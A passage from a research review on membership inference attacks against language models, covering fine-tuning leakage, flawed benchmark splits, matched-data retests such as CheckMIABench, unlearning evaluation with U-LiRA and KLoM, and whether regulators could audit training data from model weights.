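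Later results confirm that fine-tuning makes membership much easier to detect. *Win-k* (2025) tested an attack on Pythia-160M before and after fine-tuning the model on a set of document summaries. The AUC was close to 0.5 before fine-tuning, so the attack could not distinguish the summaries chosen for training from the others until the model had trained on them. The AUC rose substantially after one epoch and again after two, then began to level off.

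In *PrivAuditor*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared seven attacks on several models and fine-tuning methods. The most effective attack overall compared the fine-tuned model's loss with a reference model's. It had an AUC of 0.882 on a Llama-7B model fine-tuned on documents about corporate climate policy. Leakage increased with more epochs and larger models, and decreased with more training data.

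Other tests do not support the claim of near-perfect detection. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the same loss ratio on models fine-tuned on synthetic text. On three datasets, its AUC was 0.703, 0.781 and 0.769, and it identified 4% to 9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A classifier given only the words of each text scored about 0.50, so members and non-members were well matched. *DF-MIA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the base model's loss instead of dividing by it. Across three models and three datasets, the AUCs were 0.658 to 0.850, and the method identified 1.3% to 9.8% of members at the same false positive rate.

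The size and type of the data could explain some of the gap. In the set-up that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, Pythia-2.8B trained on 10,000 texts, at least ten times as many as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a larger dataset reduces leakage. Synthetic texts may also resemble one another more than Pile texts do. But the model in that set-up trained for three epochs instead of one, which should have made detection easier. The gap between catching 93% of members and 9% is also very large, and without a corrected version of the paper, we can't know how much of it the bug explains.

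Chen and colleagues show why a ratio of total losses can miss members. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on non-members, so most of the improvement was unrelated to membership. The loss fell most on words typical of the subject, which became easier to predict in both groups. Their attack limits the influence of these words by sliding short windows across the text and counting how often the fine-tuned model's loss in a window is below the base model's, regardless of the size of the difference. Across eleven datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest other attack, and it identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

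Huang and colleagues instead improved the reference model by fine-tuning it on the texts they wanted to classify, giving more weight to those that a simpler attack had marked as likely non-members. This raised the AUC to between 0.810 and 0.929. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also uses the base model as its reference and takes little compute, requiring one pass through each of the two models per text.

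At the lower detection rates, FLoRa's failure to flag a text is almost no evidence that the text was absent from the fine-tuning data.

These studies all measured membership, so they do not confirm the extraction rates. The pattern in those rates is plausible, since training for several more epochs on a small dataset should increase memorization, but the specific percentages depend on the withdrawn paper.

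### Deploying fine-tuned models

SAFR AI Lab recommended that developers deploy a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning data is not private or if they add protection, such as differential privacy or filters that stop the model from producing memorized text. The independent results are enough to justify this caution even if the extraction rates are wrong. An output filter can block extraction, but it does not protect against an attacker who can obtain the loss on a text of their choice. Chen and colleagues point out that standard software for running language models can return the loss for every token of a prompt, so developers also need to restrict access to those values.

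Differential privacy is a direct defense against membership inference. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on news summaries with a privacy setting of $\epsilon = 15$. At that setting, the mathematical limit on an attacker's advantage is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing, but the protection was still considerable in practice. The AUC of their attack fell from 0.879 to 0.761, and the share of members it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 0.8%.

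The method of fine-tuning also affects how well the attack works. In Zhu and colleagues' test on Llama-7B, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, reduced the attack's AUC from 0.882 to 0.735. The model's accuracy on its task fell only from 67.7% to 67.4%.

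## Retests on matched data, 2025 to 2026, and what they mean for audits

Researchers who train their own model can hold back a random part of the data so that members and non-members match. Most people who study large language models get them already trained, so they have to find non-members elsewhere, and those texts usually differ from the members in ways unrelated to training.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets built this way. For each one they wrote a blind baseline, a classifier that predicts membership from the text alone and never queries a model. Such a baseline should do no better than chance on matched data, but it beat the best published attack on all eight datasets.

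The clearest case is WikiMIA, a common benchmark. Its members are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, and its non-members date from 2023 or later. The best published attack caught 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Das and colleagues caught 52.3% just by checking whether the latest date in each text was before 2023, and 94.7% with a classifier trained on the words in each text.

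Narrowing the time gap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Another group compared papers posted to arXiv in February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month. A blind baseline identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best attack identified 2.5%.

An attack that scores below a blind baseline may still be getting some information from the model, but the dataset can't show this because the same score is possible without the model.

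### How deduplication split the Pile

Das and colleagues advised researchers to use models with a clear split between training and test data, and gave the Pile as an example. That advice proved unsafe for the Pythia models in the MoPe experiments, because EleutherAI had trained them on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed only from the training part.

Suppose copies of one software license make up 1% of both the training and test parts of the original collection. Deduplication leaves one copy in the training part, while the license still makes up 1% of the test part. A sample of 1,000 test texts then contains about ten copies, and a sample of 1,000 training texts almost certainly contains none. Anyone who labels every copy of the license a non-member will be right each time without looking at the model.

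A later benchmark, MIMIR, also removed test texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. Wang and colleagues explain that this doesn't fix the mismatch, because two copies of a rare document both survive if they landed in the test part, but only one survives if they landed in the training part. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) lists blind AUCs for parts of the Pile: 0.86 for mathematics, 0.82 for GitHub code and 0.73 for arXiv papers, but only 0.53 for general web pages.

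MoPe and the supervised attacks from 2024 both took members from the training part of the data and non-members from the untouched part. This may explain their earlier scores, though that is an inference, not an established fact. It fits an odd result from 2023, when the loss attack did worse than guessing at a 25% false positive rate. Repeated boilerplate is easy to predict and would have been more common among the non-members. The supervised attacks were even more exposed to such differences because they learn whatever separates the two groups.

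### CheckMIABench

The remedy uses the order of the training data. Developers shuffle the texts before training, so the texts used before any given step come from the same distribution as those used after it. A checkpoint from that step has been trained only on the earlier texts. The four researchers presented this idea at a workshop in July 2025, in *Firm Foundations for Membership Inference Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Wang and colleagues published the final version, CheckMIABench, a year later at ACL, a conference on language processing.

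Pythia's first pass over the deduplicated Pile ends at about step 98,500. Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 97,000 and drew 1,000 members at random from the training data before that step and 1,000 non-members from the 1,500 steps after it. All the texts had gone through the same deduplication.

They checked the split with their own blind baselines, training three types of classifier on each of four numerical representations of the text. The best AUC for each representation was between 0.490 and 0.505, so these classifiers could not tell members from non-members by the text alone.

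They then ran six published attacks on five Pythia models. The attacks were MoPe; the loss attack; Min-K and Min-K++, which use only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities; Zlib, which adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses; and ReCaLL, which measures how the loss changes when another passage is placed before the text. All 30 AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, and none was significantly above 0.5.

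| Parameters | MoPe, AUC in 2023 | MoPe, AUC in 2026 | Loss attack, AUC in 2023 | Loss attack, AUC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.612 | 0.487 | 0.507 | 0.513 |
| 160M | 0.646 | 0.495 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| 410M | 0.650 | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| 1B | 0.567 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.513 |
| 2.8B | 0.565 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.506 |

MoPe's advantage disappeared at every model size, while the loss attack's AUC hardly changed. Nobody has tested why. If the mismatch in the old split caused this, it must have affected how the loss reacts to noise much more than it affected the ranking by loss.

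MoPe did better on the 70-million-parameter model, where it caught 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 1% for guessing. With 1,000 texts in each group, luck alone would produce a result that high about once in 220 tries. If the 30 results were independent, the chance of at least one that high by luck would be roughly one in eight. MoPe's rate fell to about 1.5% on the next three models and 0.6% on the largest.

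The retest used 10 noisy copies of each model, whereas Li and colleagues used 20 for models of these sizes, and it fixed the noise level at 0.005 instead of searching for the best one. The smaller number of copies can't explain the collapse in AUC. Even if random error had caused all the spread in MoPe's scores, halving the copies would lower an AUC of 0.650 only to about 0.61, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups.

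Wang and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but left MoPe out of that test. The highest of the five AUCs was 0.521, for ReCaLL, which is within sampling error of 0.5. They did not test the supervised attacks from *Pandora's White-Box* on Pythia or OLMo, although enough data was available. The attack needs 10,000 non-members, and the 1,500 steps after the Pythia checkpoint contain about 1.5 million texts. So it is still unknown whether those attacks detect anything on matched data.

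A test of this size can also miss a weak signal. An AUC of 0.51 or 0.52 would usually look like chance.

### Strong attacks do find something

Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of GPT-2-style models to run LiRA. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web text, and the other half supplied the non-members, so the two groups were matched. After one pass over the data, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. The chance-level results on CheckMIABench therefore probably reflect weak attacks more than a lack of leakage from the models.

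Each attack used 128 reference models. Doubling that to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would gain little. For a commercial model, an auditor would have to repeat something like the developer's whole training run 128 times. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to run this attack on their own benchmark.

Repetition made detection much easier. For a model with 140 million parameters, the detection AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the training data to 0.797 after ten. For a smaller model trained twice on half the data, it was 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it.

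Texts that a model trained on late were also easier to detect. CheckMIABench draws its members from the entire first pass, so the model trained on most of them tens of thousands of steps before the checkpoint. Taking members only from the last 1,500 steps before the checkpoint would make the attacks more likely to succeed, and the members and non-members would still match.

Even LiRA is unreliable about individual texts. For many texts in the training data, it had close to a 50% chance of being correct, and its answer could change with the order of that data during training. Its average performance over thousands of texts is therefore no help in a copyright case about one book.

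Attacks that need little compute did better on a newer benchmark. In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, and a blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50. The best attacks averaged 0.68, including Zlib, which had scored about 0.50 on CheckMIABench.

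Most of that success was on text from later stages of training. Zlib averaged 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on text from the middle stage, where curated math problems were especially easy to detect.

The 0.59 still conflicts with CheckMIABench, possibly in part because of how Shi and colleagues chose their non-members. They kept a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in the training data. They applied no equivalent test to members for overlap with *other* training texts, so members may contain more stock phrases, which any model finds easy to predict. The blind classifier might not detect this difference, because some categories have only about 150 texts of each kind. That gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.03, before accounting for the classifier's limited training data.

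### Why a weak attack cannot certify unlearning

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a failed attack can mislead an auditor. The researchers trained 256 image classifiers and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images. They then compared a weak attack, which applied a single rule to all images, with a strong one, U-LiRA. U-LiRA adapts LiRA by comparing models that unlearned a particular image with models that never saw it.

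Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the weak attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the weak attack's. The weak attack still ranked the methods in a similar order, so it may be good enough for choosing between them.

The gap was wider on a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 300 planted ones, split equally among random strings, invented personal details and false answers. They then tried to make the model unlearn one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy never dropped below 80% for the personal details or the false answers.

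Attack success on the random strings fell at first, then rose again as unlearning continued, because the method had pushed the loss on those strings so high that they stood out. An auditor who checks only for suspiciously low loss would pass that model.

Unlearning can also expose the data that isn't deleted. In the image experiments, one method made nearly 70% of the remaining examples easier to identify. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report something similar even when the developer retrains from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the share of remaining images that an attack correctly flagged rose from 80% to 91%. That rise alone doesn't prove greater exposure, since an attack that flagged more images overall, whether correctly or not, could also produce it. But an audit that tests only the deleted data would miss any such effect.

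### How Neel's unlearning papers measure success

Neel's work on unlearning uses a more demanding standard. It asks whether the unlearned model behaves like a model retrained without the data. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, a paper with Neel as senior author, measure this with KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 models on everything except the data to be forgotten.
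2. Train 100 models on all the data, then run the unlearning method on each.
3. Pick an example and record its margin in all 200 models. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favors the correct answer over the others.
4. Sort each group's 100 margins into 20 bins, which gives two histograms.
5. Compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
6. Repeat for other examples, including ones the model should remember and ones it never saw.

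If $p_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of unlearned models, the score for an example is

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b p_b \log \frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

A score of 0 means the histograms are identical. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, the score is about 0.51. The score reaches a cap of about 12 when the histograms don't overlap.

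KLoM catches a failure that U-LiRA misses. Suppose an unlearning method makes the model give the same output for every input. Forgotten and unseen examples then look identical, so U-LiRA is right only half the time and the method passes. KLoM would give that model a bad score because it compares the model with retrained ones, which still work. Georgiev and colleagues got a nearly perfect U-LiRA result from a real method by letting it cut the model's accuracy on new images by 20%.

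They used KLoM to test a method that fine-tunes a model to copy the outputs of retrained models. It needed less than 5% of the computing that full retraining takes, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forgotten data. But the method requires outputs from retrained models, and it is meant to make retraining unnecessary. Their practical version predicts those outputs instead, and it came close to the same quality. The 5% figure excludes the one-time computing needed to learn to make the predictions, for which they trained 20,000 models.

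Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, apply the same standard to language models. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and puts the examples to be forgotten in the prompt with wrong labels. To test it, they fine-tuned 10 models on different subsets of the data. They fitted one bell curve to the scores of models that had trained on the examples and then unlearned them, and another to the scores of models that had never trained on them. They then used a likelihood ratio to measure how easily an attacker could tell the two groups apart. Ten models give only rough curves, and the test covers only the model's answers. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the model as it was before unlearning.

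Both tests evaluate an unlearning method and require running it many times, so an auditor with one finished model and no budget for retraining can't use either. KLoM has so far been practical only for image classifiers with few classes, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that extending their approach to language models would take a lot of compute.

### Could a regulator audit a company from its weights?

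In its 2024 blog post on *Pandora's White-Box*, SAFR AI Lab proposed a way for regulators to check whether a company had trained a model on a given text. The company would hand over the model's weights and as few as 1,000 training examples, rather than its whole training set. The regulator would use them to train a supervised attack and then run the attack on the text.

The evidence for this proposal is no longer reliable because it comes from the withdrawn paper, which tested the attack on the mismatched Pile split. Nobody has published a retest on matched data.

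A supervised attack has to learn from non-members as well as members, but the proposal in the post's policy section mentions only training examples, although an earlier passage about courts asks for both. If the regulator collected recent web pages as non-members, it would repeat WikiMIA's flaw, and the classifier would learn to recognize old text rather than training data. Only the company can supply properly matched non-members, and only if it set them aside at random before training.

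The regulator would also have to trust the company's choice of examples, since a carefully picked sample could produce a classifier that misses the disputed material. Even an honest random sample may not help with an unusual text. Shi and colleagues found that supervised attacks performed worse on types of text they had not been trained on, and a disputed novel may look very little like 1,000 random web pages.

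For a regulator that can compel disclosure, it is simpler to search the training data. Shi and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 with an index that finds exact token sequences across the whole corpus. A company could run such searches under supervision without handing over the data, but the regulator would still need some assurance that the index was complete.

Membership inference is more useful for measuring how much a model retains, which searching the data cannot show. For that purpose, Wang and colleagues ask developers to deduplicate all their data together before splitting off a random test set. A developer who has already finished training could instead provide a checkpoint and the order of the data. Either would let an auditor compare the attack with a blind baseline and see whether the attack got any information from the model.
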